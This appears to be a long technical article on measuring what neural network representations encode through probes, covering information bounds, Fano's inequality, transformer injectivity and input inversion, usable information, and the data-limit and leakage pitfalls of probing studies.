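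In Basque, the estimated gain is −0.06 bits. The true gain cannot be negative, so this must be due to estimation error. If we ignore sampling error in the test set, the BERT probe's KL divergence must be at least 0.06 bits. In Turkish it must be at least 0.13 bits, more than a third of the probe's loss. The estimates were negative in six of the eleven languages.

Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative gains to limited training data. In principle, a probe could work out which word a BERT vector stands for and then predict at least as well as the fastText probe, but it would have to learn to do this from the examples. But the amount of data cannot be the whole explanation, because the gain was positive in Marathi, which had by far the least data, and negative in Finnish, which had more than twice as much as Basque.

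The two control functions also indicate how large the errors are. Both sets of vectors identify the word and nothing else, so if no two words share a vector, both sets hold the same information about the label. In English, the loss was 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.64 bits with one-hot vectors. The 0.25-bit difference would then come entirely from the probes. A probe on one-hot vectors has no basis for predicting the label of a word missing from its training data, whereas an unfamiliar word's fastText vector may resemble those of familiar words.

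That difference is larger than the 0.16 bits that BERT appears to add in English. The losses show only that the true gain in English is between 0 and 0.39 bits, because the information fastText lacks cannot exceed its probe's loss. By the same reasoning, BERT's vector for an English word lacks at most 0.23 bits of the information the full sentence holds about that word's part of speech. Pimentel and colleagues also prove, under a mild assumption, that BERT's vectors for all the words in a sentence, taken together, lack none of the sentence's information.

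The results were more consistent on a second task, labelling the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject or object. The estimated gain over fastText was positive in all eleven languages, from 0.05 bits in Turkish to 0.55 in English. Context presumably matters more for this task, so the true gain is more likely to exceed the errors.

### What accuracy shows about information

Many probing studies report only accuracy. An inequality that Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s turns an error rate into a bound on information. If a predictor that sees only Z is wrong a fraction e of the time, and there are K possible labels, then:

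H(Y|Z) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K − 1)

Here h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e), the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. The inequality follows from counting the bits needed to tell the true label to someone who already knows the predictor's guess. Saying whether the guess is right takes h(e) bits on average. If it is wrong, saying which of the other K − 1 labels is correct takes at most log₂(K − 1) more bits.

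In Pimentel and colleagues' English data there are 16 parts of speech, and the BERT probe was right 95% of the time. The first term is 0.29 bits and the second is 0.05 × log₂ 15, or 0.20 bits, so at most 0.48 bits of uncertainty remain. BERT's vectors must therefore hold at least 3.13 bits about the label. The log loss gave a better bound of 3.38 bits because it reflects how the probe spread its probability over the possible labels, whereas Fano's inequality allows for the worst case, in which every wrong label is equally likely. *Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) presents the right-hand side as the exact maximum of H(Y|Z) for a given error rate and number of labels, so the error rate alone cannot give a better bound.

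Accuracy can give a better bound than log loss when a probe's probabilities are poor. All three probes for the noisy coin are right 90% of the time, and Fano's inequality gives the correct 0.53 bits for each, including the overconfident one. In the exclusive-or example, the linear probe's accuracy of three cases out of four implies that Z holds at least 0.19 bits about the label, although the probe's log loss gives no positive lower bound.

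As the example with a sign and five levels showed, a representation can lose information without any loss of accuracy. Fano's inequality helps to bound this loss. Suppose a label has two values and the best achievable accuracy is 75%. Then H(Y|Z) is at most 0.81 bits by Fano's inequality, and at least 0.5 bits by a bound from Kovalevskij, which *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* (2013) discusses alongside Fano's. Both extremes can occur in the same task. If half the inputs determine the label and the other half leave its two values equally likely, the best accuracy from X is 75% and H(Y|X) is 0.5 bits. A representation that keeps the best guess but not which kind of input it came from also allows 75% accuracy, but H(Y|Z) is 0.81 bits. It has lost 0.31 bits, the most that the two bounds allow at this accuracy.

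### Choosing a ceiling

The usual ceiling is a model trained end to end, with all its weights trained to predict Y from X. Its loss is in the same units as the probe's and is measured on the same labels. But that loss may be well above the best possible, particularly if the labelled dataset is small. A probe on a frozen model that has already learned from millions of other examples can then have an advantage over a reference model trained from scratch.

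*Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (Theisen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested how close trained models come to the lowest achievable error rate. The researchers created artificial versions of standard image collections with normalizing flows, networks that turn random noise into pictures through reversible steps. Because the steps are reversible, they don't change the lowest achievable error rate, which can be calculated from the noise. Strong image classifiers came very close to this rate in some cases but not in others.

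A probe can also be less accurate than the frozen model on the task the model was trained for. Sevetlidis reports that, in the iNaturalist experiment, the encoders trained to classify families did so with about 82.5% accuracy, but a new linear probe on the wide encoder's vectors reached only 78.9%. If the encoder's own output layer used those same vectors, as is usual, the difference is due to the probe, not to lost information.

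Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) show, in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, that a model can exceed another common ceiling, which is how often human annotators agree with each other. They simulated two annotators who labelled examples with some randomness, and trained a model on their labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model's agreement with the annotators averaged 0.67, while the annotators' agreement with each other averaged 0.58. The model scored higher because it makes its best guess every time and adds no randomness of its own. If two annotators each independently choose label 1 for an example 80% of the time, they agree 68% of the time, but a model that always chooses 1 agrees with each of them 80% of the time. Models that lacked an important variable the annotators had used did worse than the annotators.

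It is better to use several annotators' labels to estimate the label probabilities for each input, and from these the best achievable loss or error rate. This works only if the annotators' labels come from the same process as the task's labels. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, examine CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 small pictures. The estimated minimum error was higher than the error of a strong image classifier. The annotators had seen shrunken pictures, whereas the original labels were based on the full-size ones, so the annotators were less certain than they should have been.

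Correcting the probabilities to match the observed frequencies doesn't always give the right minimum error. Suppose half the pictures are cats and half are dogs, and everyone can tell them apart. Giving every picture a 50% chance of being a cat matches the overall frequency but implies a minimum error of 50%, when the true minimum is zero.

Having few annotators also biases the estimate. If a label is equally likely to take either of two values, three annotators will all agree a quarter of the time, and the example will look certain. Entropy estimates based on raw counts are therefore too low on average, which sets the ceiling too high and exaggerates the deficit. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, tried several corrections on GoEmotions, a collection of online comments with about three annotators each. Depending on the method,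 the estimated share of one classifier's errors that no model could avoid ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%. The only conclusion that held up under Inoshita's checks was that at least about a third of the errors were unavoidable.

With synthetic data, researchers can calculate the best possible loss exactly. In Sevetlidis's example, the full input consists of a sign S, a variable T with five levels and an irrelevant variable U, and the best log loss is 0.5038 nats. A predictor trained on 10,000 examples of the full input had a slightly higher loss, 0.5073 nats, because it had to estimate a probability for each of 70 combinations. Trained predictors had losses of 0.5624 nats with S alone and 0.5043 nats with (S,T). The table converts the resulting deficits to bits.

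| Z | True deficit | Measured against the trained reference model | Measured against the known optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.084 | 0.079 | 0.085 |
| (S,T) | 0 | −0.004 | 0.001 |

The trained reference model makes both deficits look too small, and one of them negative. Replacing it with the known optimum removes the reference model's KL from the calculation and leaves only the probe's. Apart from sampling error, the measured deficit is then an upper bound on the true one, so a value near zero is good evidence that Z is sufficient. But the optimum is known only for the artificial task. Researchers can use such a task to check whether their probes can detect sufficiency when it is present, but for real pictures or sentences they still have to estimate the ceiling.

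## Lossless representations and usable information

For many language models, the information deficit may be zero whatever the task, which would leave a probe with nothing to test. The argument assumes that no two inputs have the same representation. Each value of Z then belongs to exactly one input, so there is an inverse function g that turns Z back into X, however hard g may be to compute. Applying the data processing inequality twice gives:

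I(X;Y) ≥ I(Z;Y) ≥ I(g(Z);Y) = I(X;Y)

The first inequality holds because the model computes Z from X, and the second because g takes only Z as input. The output of g is X, so the chain begins and ends with the same quantity and all its terms are equal. Z therefore holds exactly as much information as X about every possible label.

Pimentel and colleagues proved that BERT's vectors keep all of a sentence's information, assuming that BERT never gives the same vector to two words from different sentences or positions. Possible sentences are countable, whereas vectors of real numbers form a continuum, so such a coincidence should have probability zero. Under this assumption, even a single word's vector identifies the whole sentence. They concluded that a perfect probe would teach researchers about language, such as how far context determines a word's part of speech, but nothing about BERT. A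 network with random weights would pass the same test if it also kept every input distinct.

### Do different inputs get different vectors?

Pimentel and colleagues argued that their assumption was mild but did not prove that it holds. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a version of it for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most language models that generate text. These models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. The proof is about the vector at the last token, which depends on the whole prompt.

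The distance between any two prompts' vectors is an analytic function of the model's weights. Analyticity is a strong form of smoothness, and it implies that the distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. If the initial weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability that the two prompts have the same vector is zero. They then show that training by gradient descent cannot map a set of weights with volume to a set without volume, so this probability remains zero after training. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result holds for all pairs of them at once.

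They also searched for collisions in trained models, counting two prompts as colliding if their vectors were less than a millionth apart. They found none among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two vectors were 0.62 apart. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest vectors, and found no collisions among the more than 343 billion resulting pairs.

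The proof assumes unlimited numerical precision, but computers round. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) calculates how much rounding is safe. Suppose the closest two vectors in a set are a distance m apart, each vector has d coordinates, and we round every coordinate to the nearest multiple of δ. No coordinate moves by more than δ/2, so no vector moves by more than √d × δ/2. Two vectors can become identical only if their combined movement is at least m, so all the vectors stay distinct if δ is less than m/√d. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose vectors have 4,096 coordinates, this bound is m/64.

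Von Strauss found no collisions among prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts, either at the model's usual 16-bit precision or with the vectors rounded to 8 bits. Rounding the vectors to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none when they rounded the weights, rather than the vectors, to 4 bits, presumably because vectors computed from coarse weights can still take a huge number of values. A collision reduces the information about a label only if the colliding inputs have different label probabilities.

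Numerical precision limits the length of text that one vector can uniquely identify. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, each token takes about 17 bits to specify, so there are more sequences of 4,000 tokens than possible vectors, and some sequences must share a vector. Nearly all such sequences are gibberish, so real texts of that length may still have different vectors. However, Von Strauss found that as prompts became longer, the hardest ones to separate moved closer together relative to the number of tokens in which they differed.

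Some ways of building a representation make collisions certain or likely:

- **Pooling.** Averaging fixed word vectors gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same representation. BERT's vectors depend on context, so their averages would usually differ, but the proof for decoder-only models does not cover averages.
- **Narrow layers.** With unlimited precision, one number could encode every sentence. Eight 16-bit numbers have room for only 128 bits, or about seven arbitrary tokens. Units that replace negative values with zero can also merge inputs, and they fall outside the assumptions of the proof.
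- **Noise.** Nikolaou and colleagues show that exact recovery, one token at a time, survives noise smaller than half the distance between the vectors of competing tokens. Larger noise can make one input's vector look like another's, and information is then lost.
- **Reading an early token.** In a decoder-only model, the vector for the first word is the same in "love is blind" and "love thy neighbour", although "love" is a noun in one and a verb in the other. A probe on that vector cannot tell them apart, however powerful it is.

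The lossless argument is therefore strong for the last token of a decoder-only model, or for all its tokens together, but weaker for many of the vectors that researchers probe.

### An inverse that nobody can compute

Knowing that an inverse exists does not provide a way to compute it, but Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm, SIPIT, that computes it when the vectors at every position are available. The first vector depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens until one reproduces that vector, then does the same for the second position, and so on. It needs at most as many trials as the length of the prompt times the size of the vocabulary. On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered every 20-token prompt it was tested on, in 28 seconds on average. Trying the tokens in random order instead took more than an hour.

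Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a different search on GPT-2. The search adjusts a continuous vector first and chooses a matching token only at the end. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% when they doubled the number of search steps and widened the shortlist from 2,000 tokens to 10,000. The model's vectors held the same information in both cases, so the improvement came from the extra computation used to read them.

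Recovery is much harder from the last vector alone, because the search can no longer go one token at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this case to future work. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) froze several small models and trained a decoder, usually as large as the model, to reconstruct a text of 512 tokens from the last vector. With a transformer trained to predict the next token, the decoder got 5.0% of the tokens right, hardly better than the 4.7% with an untrained transformer. Autoencoders did far better, and one trained on texts of 256 tokens reached 99.6%.

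To check the method, Badger trained new decoders for frozen autoencoders known to store their input. In one design, the new decoder recovered 77% of the tokens, compared with 92% for the original. The method therefore misses some information. If next-token models stored text in the same way, this loss would be far too small to explain a score of 5%. But unlike a next-token model, an autoencoder learns to arrange its vectors for a decoder, so the check cannot show whether the method would recover text stored in a form that is harder to decode.

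Badger calls a model invertible only if someone can find its inverse with a feasible amount of computation, set at about 24 hours on an H100, a chip used to train AI models. By this standard the next-token models are not invertible, although Nikolaou and colleagues' proof suggests that their vectors identify the input. The two results are compatible because mutual information does not measure the computation needed to recover the input.

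### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that does take it into account. They fix a family V of permitted probes and compare two losses. H_V(Y) is the lowest expected log loss that a probe in V can reach, or come arbitrarily close to, without seeing Z. H_V(Y|Z) is the lowest when it does see Z. Usable information is the difference:

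I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z)

In the exclusive-or example, usable information is zero for linear probes, which gain nothing from the two bits, and 1 bit for MLPs.

The family must include probes that ignore Z and make the same prediction for every input. Linear probes and MLPs can do this when their weights on Z are zero. Usable information is therefore never negative, and it is zero if Z and Y are independent.

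Computation can create usable information, although it cannot create mutual information. Suppose an analyst wants to predict the topics of encrypted messages. If the encryption can be broken given enough computing time, the encrypted text and the plain text hold the same mutual information about the topic. But if V contains only ordinary text classifiers, the encrypted text holds almost no usable information about the topic, and decrypting it creates a great deal.

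This is consistent with the data processing inequality. Decrypting a message and then classifying the plain text is one way to predict the topic from the encrypted message. A predictor with unlimited computation could do both steps, so it would gain nothing from having the message decrypted first. An ordinary text classifier cannot do the decryption, so the combined procedure lies outside V. The layers of a network can help a probe in the same way that decryption helps the classifier, which is why linear probes in ResNet-50 did better with depth even though no block added information.

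Widening V cannot raise the lowest achievable loss. If a family U contains every probe in V, the best probe in V is also in U, so H_U(Y|Z) ≤ H_V(Y|Z). If the family contains every possible function, one probe gives the true label probabilities for each value of Z. That probe has a KL divergence of zero and a loss of H(Y|Z), so usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

A wider family can also lower H_V(Y), the loss without Z, so in principle usable information could fall as V grows. This is rarely a concern in classification, because most probes can output any fixed set of class probabilities, including the true class frequencies, so H_V(Y) already equals the entropy H(Y). Widening V then cannot lower usable information, which is at most I(Z;Y).

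Usable information also depends on direction, as the arrow in the notation indicates. If h is a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, like those used in cryptography, an efficient probe can predict h(X) from X but can predict little about X from h(X). Xu and colleagues show that usable information equals the variance explained by linear regression when the label is a number and V consists of linear predictors with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise. They also prove that a sample gives a reliable estimate of usable information if V is not too complex.

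### Sufficiency for a chosen family

Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, apply the same idea to sufficiency. They call a representation V-sufficient if no other representation gives probes in V more usable information about the label. This criterion can distinguish between two representations that have equal mutual information with the label.

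For example, one representation might hold two random bits, Z₁ and Z₂, and another might hold Z₁ and the exclusive-or of Z₁ and Z₂. Each pair determines the other, so both representations have the same mutual information with any label.

| Representation | Mutual information, either label | Linear probes, label Z₁ XOR Z₂ | Linear probes, label Z₂ | MLPs, either label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z₁, Z₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
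| Z₁, Z₁ XOR Z₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

*Mutual information, and usable information for each probe family, in bits.*

With linear probes, the second representation is better for predicting the exclusive-or, and the first is better for predicting Z₂. With MLP probes, either representation is sufficient for both tasks.

V-sufficiency compares Z with the best possible representation, which may be better than the raw input. An encoder with no limits could work out the probability of each label given X and store it in a form that even a linear probe can read. The best achievable loss is then H(Y|X), and the shortfall of an actual representation has two parts:

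H_V(Y|Z) − H(Y|X) = [H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X)] + [H_V(Y|Z) − H(Y|Z)]

The first bracket is the information deficit. The second is information that Z holds but no probe in V can read, and more training data would not reduce it. Both brackets are zero for a V-sufficient representation, so it is also sufficient in the ordinary sense. But a sufficient representation need not be V-sufficient. In the exclusive-or example, the deficit is zero, but the second bracket is one bit for linear probes.

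Under this definition, whether a representation is sufficient depends on V, the probe family. If V contains every function, a representation that keeps all inputs distinct is sufficient for every task. If V is very restricted, a representation is sufficient only if the answer is almost explicit in it. Comparisons between models also depend on V. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) shows that two representations can appear different under a limited predictor and identical under a more flexible one. A claim that a representation is sufficient in this sense is therefore incomplete unless it specifies V.

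Dubois and colleagues also define minimality relative to V. A V-sufficient representation is V-minimal if probes in V cannot tell apart examples that have the same label. Dubois and colleagues measure this by giving arbitrary labels to the examples within each class and testing how well a probe can learn them. Their training method, the decodable information bottleneck, rewards an encoder for usable information about the true labels and penalizes it for usable information about the arbitrary ones.

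They prove that this helps probes generalize when the input determines the label. A probe in V that fits the training data as well as possible will then also have the lowest possible loss on new data, because it cannot treat a new example differently from a training example of the same class. Across 562 trained networks, they found that generalization correlated strongly with how close the hidden representations came to being V-minimal.

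### Limiting the examples instead of the probe

A probe may also fail because it has too few labelled examples, even if its family contains a good solution. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, object that the lossless argument describes an observer who knows the true probabilities. They propose Bayesian mutual information, which measures what an agent can extract after learning from a particular set of N examples:

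I_θ(Z→Y | d_N) = H_θ(Y | d_N) − H_θ(Y | Z, d_N)

Here θ stands for the agent's model, including its initial beliefs, and d_N for the examples. Each term on the right is the agent's expected log loss on real data, first without Z and then with it.

Unlike usable information, Bayesian mutual information can be negative. Suppose two fair coins are independent, but the agent initially believes they match two-thirds of the time. If it predicts the second coin without seeing the first, its expected loss is 1 bit. After seeing the first, it predicts a match too confidently and its expected loss rises to 1.08 bits, so the Bayesian mutual information is −0.08 bits. Enough examples would correct this belief. As the data grow without limit, Bayesian mutual information approaches the usable information for the agent's family of models, or the full mutual information if that family contains the true distribution.

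Pimentel and Cotterell plotted usable information against the number of examples for the two tasks in the earlier BERT study, labelling parts of speech and grammatical relations. With very little data, an agent using BERT's vectors did worse than one that ignored them and learned only how common each label was. With the larger English dataset, the vectors of ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT, gave the most information. The ranking of two representations can therefore change with the amount of data, even if both keep everything in the input.

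### Computed answers and copied inputs

A high score from a powerful probe doesn't show whether the model computed the answer or only passed on the input. In *When sufficiency is insufficient*, Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) use the term "readout fallacy" for the assumption that a network has computed a quantity because a decoder can obtain it from the network's activity. They studied posteriors, the probabilities of each possible value of a hidden quantity given noisy observations.

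Their main example is an experiment that Orhan and Ma published in 2017. A network learned to estimate a quantity from two noisy cues. Its frozen hidden layer then became part of a larger network, which also received a third cue and combined all three optimally. This suggested that the hidden layer represented the posterior given the first two cues. But the larger network would have done equally well if the hidden layer had just copied those cues.

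Kalburge and Lengyel therefore added a test of minimality. In their method, the functional information bottleneck, one probe is trained to recover the posterior and another to reconstruct the input. If the network has computed the posterior and discarded the rest, the first probe should succeed and the second should do badly. They used probe losses instead of mutual information, which is hard to estimate and does not show whether later neurons could use the information.

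They trained networks on three tasks for which they could calculate the correct posterior. In cue combination, the network had to estimate a single quantity from the responses of two groups of 50 simulated neurons. In coordinate transformation, each group responded to a different quantity, and the network had to estimate the sum of the two quantities. The strength of each group's response was a nuisance variable that changed from trial to trial. The networks for these two tasks had one hidden layer of 200 units. The third task was Kalman filtering, in which a recurrent network with 13 hidden units tracked a changing quantity through 40 noisy measurements.

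Kalburge and Lengyel used an MLP with 512 hidden units as the posterior probe and trained a linear probe on the same target. For the first two tasks, they trained an MLP with 200 hidden units to reconstruct the whole input. For Kalman filtering, they trained separate probes to recover the latest measurement and those one, two, four and seven steps earlier. They compared the results with those from two artificial representations, one that copied the input and one built directly from the correct posterior.

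In the first two tasks, the MLP recovered the posterior fairly well from the trained networks. But the input could be reconstructed from them about as well as from the copies, so these networks had rearranged the input without compressing it. The results were similar for response strengths not seen in training, except that when the strengths lay outside the training range, some networks discarded input information but also lost part of the posterior. These networks kept a good estimate of the quantity, but their level of uncertainty was fixed regardless of how reliable each trial was.

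The recurrent networks discarded more information, especially about older measurements, though less than an optimal filter would. Posteriors were harder to recover from them than from either artificial representation, and became harder to recover during training. With the hidden layer reduced to five units, the networks still tracked the quantity well but did not develop a compact code for the posterior.

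A network might keep the input and also store the posterior in an easily readable form. Kalburge and Lengyel call this a weak probabilistic representation, and they looked for it with the linear probe. In cue combination, the linear probe succeeded, but it also succeeded on a plain copy of the input. In coordinate transformation, the gap between the linear probe and the MLP was about the same before and after training. In Kalman filtering, they found little sign of an easily readable posterior.

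These findings undermine the claim that the network performed the calculation, but a probe can still test retention because a copied input is sufficient for the task. The minimality test also depends on the choice of probe, since a failed reconstruction shows only that a particular decoder could not recover the input. If a language model's last vector identifies the whole prompt, an unlimited decoder would always recover the prompt, so the vector would count as minimal only if the task required the entire prompt. Kalburge and Lengyel used large decoders to reduce this problem, but left the effect of decoder size to later work.

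## Limited data, overfitting and leakage

Usable information depends on the best probe in a family, but researchers only have the probe that training finds from a limited set of labelled vectors. That probe may overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns in the training set as well as the real relationship between Z and Y. Overfitting lowers the loss on the training set, so Z looks more informative there than it is. On new examples, the chance patterns do not recur, so fitting them adds errors and makes Z look less informative than it is.

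For a given probe family V, the right answer lies between the two losses. If training finds the probe with the lowest loss on the training set, then on average over possible training sets:

training loss ≤ H_V(Y|Z) ≤ loss on new examples

The best probe in V has an average loss of H_V(Y|Z) on a random sample. A probe chosen to minimize loss on that sample does at least as well on it, but on new examples no probe in V has a lower average loss than the best one.

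### Fitting 2,000 random labels

Suppose a layer of a language model returns vectors of 4,096 numbers, and a researcher has 2,000 of these vectors, each labelled 0 or 1. A linear probe has 4,096 weights and a constant. It fits the training set perfectly if it gives a score of +1 to every example labelled 1 and −1 to every example labelled 0, which requires solving 2,000 linear equations in 4,097 unknowns. If no vector is a weighted sum of the others, these equations have a solution whatever the labels are. Multiplying the weights and the constant by a large enough number then brings the training loss arbitrarily close to zero. So even if the labels were coin flips, the probe could reach 100% accuracy on the training set, and an estimate based on its training loss would show about one bit of information about the label.

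A probe can still overfit when there are more examples than coordinates. By a theorem Thomas Cover published in 1965, a linear probe of this size can fit half of all possible labellings of 8,194 vectors. A wide MLP has many more weights and can usually fit larger sets.

A small change to the example shows the opposite error. Suppose the first coordinate is a copy of the label that is wrong one time in ten, and the other 4,095 are random noise from a normal distribution with the same variance. Z then holds 0.53 bits about the label, and a probe that uses only the first coordinate is right 90% of the time. The smallest weights that give all 2,000 training examples their target scores include a weight of about 0.39 on the useful coordinate. On a new example, the noise coordinates together shift the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.71, so a probe with these weights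 is right on only about 67% of new examples. By Fano's inequality, this accuracy implies only that Z holds at least 0.08 bits about the label.

Accuracy also depends on the remedy. Penalizing large weights raises it to only about 68% at best, because the penalty shrinks the useful weight along with the others. A penalty that drives most weights to exactly zero would find the useful coordinate in the same vectors, using the same family of linear functions.

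### A bound on the sampling error

Xu and colleagues prove a limit on how far an estimate of usable information can be from the true value. Their estimate uses the lowest losses that V can reach on the sample itself, first without Z and then with it. With probability at least 1 − 2δ:

|estimate − I_V(Z→Y)| ≤ 4R_N + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

N is the number of examples, and B is a cap on the size of the log probabilities a probe can output. If no probe ever assigns a label a probability below 0.001, B is 6.9 nats. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the second term is 0.38 nats, or 0.54 bits. A million examples would reduce it to 0.05 bits.

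R_N is the Rademacher complexity of the family V, which measures how well its probes can fit noise. To calculate it, we give every example a random plus or minus sign, multiply each log probability by its example's sign, and find the probe in V with the highest average. R_N is the mean of this highest average over many draws of the signs. A family with only one probe has a complexity of zero, because it cannot adapt to the signs. A family that can fit any labelling, as in the example with 2,000 vectors, can output a log probability near zero on every plus and −6.9 on every minus, so its complexity is about 3.45 nats. The first term of the bound is then about 20 bits, which is useless for a label with 1 bit of entropy.

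For many families the complexity shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving the bound takes four times as much data. The bound covers the worst case, and actual errors are often much smaller.

With a fixed dataset, a richer family V brings usable information closer to the mutual information I(Z;Y), but it also widens the bound on the estimation error. Xu and colleagues work out a special case in which V consists of linear predictors with a cap on the total size of their weights. The bound then depends on the lengths of the vectors and on N, but not on the number of coordinates. A researcher can therefore reduce estimation error by restricting the weights, but this excludes any good probe that needs larger ones.

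The earlier confidence interval for a test loss applies to new examples without a complexity term, because the probe is fixed before it is evaluated on them. But the interval is for the expected loss of the trained probe, which may be much higher than that of the best probe in V.

### Four sources of error in frozen encoders

*Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang, 2023) examines how much of a typical probe's error comes from limited data. It covers 169 image encoders, most of which had learned from unlabelled pictures or from pictures with captions. The encoders span 28 training objectives and seven years of research. A linear probe on each encoder classified ImageNet pictures into 1,000 classes.

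They split the test error into four parts by changing which pictures they used to train and score the probe:

- Approximation error comes from the limits of the architecture. They estimated it by the training error of a network with the same architecture that had learned from the labels directly.
- Representation usability error arises because the encoder's own training did not arrange the classes so that a linear probe could separate them. It is the probe's training error minus the approximation error.
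- Probe generalization error comes from the limited number of labelled vectors. To measure it, they withheld 50,000 training pictures from the probe but not from the encoder, and subtracted the probe's training error from its error on those pictures.
- Encoder generalization error arises because the encoder, too, learned from a limited set of pictures. It is the further increase in error on test pictures that neither the encoder nor the probe had seen.

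The table shows five of the encoders. The last column gives the test error of a probe trained on only three pictures per class.

| Encoder | Approximation | Usability | Probe gen. | Encoder gen. | Test error | Three pictures per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotNet, ResNet-50 | 0.85 | 36.22 | 21.71 | 0.19 | 58.96 | 94 |
| MAE, ViT-B/16 | 1.00 | 20.42 | 9.46 | 3.12 | 34.00 | 78 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 21.42 | 3.34 | 25.83 | 64 |
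| SwAV, wide ResNet-50 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 19.85 | 3.67 | 23.76 | 63 |
| MSN, ViT-L/16 | 0.55 | 4.54 | 12.60 | 7.96 | 25.66 | 37 |

*Errors in percentage points. Each encoder's training method comes first, then its network.*

Usability was the largest source of error in early encoders such as RotNet (2018). It fell steadily until 2019, and probe generalization has been the largest source since then. For DINO, probe generalization accounts for 21 of the 26 points of error.

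The representation may still be responsible for part of those 21 points of DINO's error. A ResNet-50 vector has 2,048 numbers, so a linear probe for 1,000 classes has about two million weights, more than there are training pictures. Such a probe may reach a very low training error partly by memorizing. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the training error underestimates the error of the best linear probe. Some of what they count as probe generalization may therefore be poor usability. Their extreme case is a one-hot representation of the inputs, on which a linear probe fits the training set perfectly but learns nothing about new inputs.

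### How much data a probe needs

The amount of data a probe needs depends on the representation. In the table, SwAV's encoder has a lower error than MSN's when the probe trains on all of ImageNet, but a much higher error when it trains on three images per class. In all five categories of encoder that Dubois and colleagues compared, the best encoder with full data differed from the best with three images per class.

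Among encoders that differed only in vector length, longer vectors had lower usability error but higher probe generalization error, and the two effects were almost equal in size. Usability depended more on the number of directions along which the vectors varied than on the number of coordinates.

An experiment on a single encoder, MUGS, separates this effect from the amount of information. A vector from its last block had 384 numbers, and joining the vectors from its last four blocks gave 1,536. The longer vector contains the shorter one, so it holds at least as much information about any label. Probes on the longer vector scored slightly higher with all the labels (77.3% against 77.0%) but much lower with three pictures per class (49.6% against 57.9%), so a researcher with few labels would have ranked the two representations in the wrong order.

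Shortening the vectors before probing can reduce the number of training examples a probe needs, but it may discard information. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) compressed vectors of 10,752 numbers to 128 before training linear and MLP probes. The probes' accuracies with 2,000 and 5,000 examples differed by less than 3 points.

### Relatives on both sides of the split

A probe's score on new examples is reliable only to the extent that those examples are independent of the training set. Leakage occurs when the probe, or the researcher choosing it, has access to information that would not be available for new inputs. This often happens when a dataset contains several items from one source and a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set.

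Flexible probes can gain the most from this. In *Refnd*, Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how strongly different peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, act against the bacterium *E. coli*. They used a frozen protein language model to turn each peptide into a vector of 960 numbers, then trained a linear probe and an MLP with 1,920 hidden units on these vectors. Many of the 11,059 peptides were slight variations on one another, so the researchers compared three ways of splitting them, with training sets of equal size.

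| Split | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.664 |
| By clusters of similar sequences | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Stricter separation of similar sequences | 0.516 | 0.505 |

*Correlation between predicted and measured strength, averaged over ten splits.*

The MLP's lead under the random split disappears under the strictest split, which suggests that the MLP had learned to recognize families of peptides and recall how strong their members were. Without the stricter test, the lead would look like evidence that the vectors hold information only a nonlinear probe can read. Family recognition may not explain all of the lead, because in one random split the MLP was also ahead, by 0.498 to 0.448, on the test peptides least similar to anything in the training set, though there were only 231 of them.

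Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, found a similar problem with MLP probes that predict whether a language model has answered a question correctly. Their dataset has several questions about each person. When the train-test split kept each person's questions together, the probe's ranking score (chance is 0.5) was 0.681 for Mistral and 0.713 for Qwen. When questions were split at random, the scores rose to 0.867 and 0.863. Some of the increase may come from a switch between cross-validation and a single held-out set, but a second detector, based on how the model's answers change when key words are missing, gained less than 0.03 from the same switch.

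The frozen model can make the problem worse by grouping its vectors by source. Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, trained encoders on videos of a swinging pendulum and added a fixed pattern of visual noise to each recording. Under a standard training objective, the vectors formed a separate cluster for each recording instead of a single ring that followed the pendulum's angle. A flexible probe trained on some frames from a recording could learn the angles within that recording's cluster, then score well on the remaining frames without learning anything that applies to a new recording.

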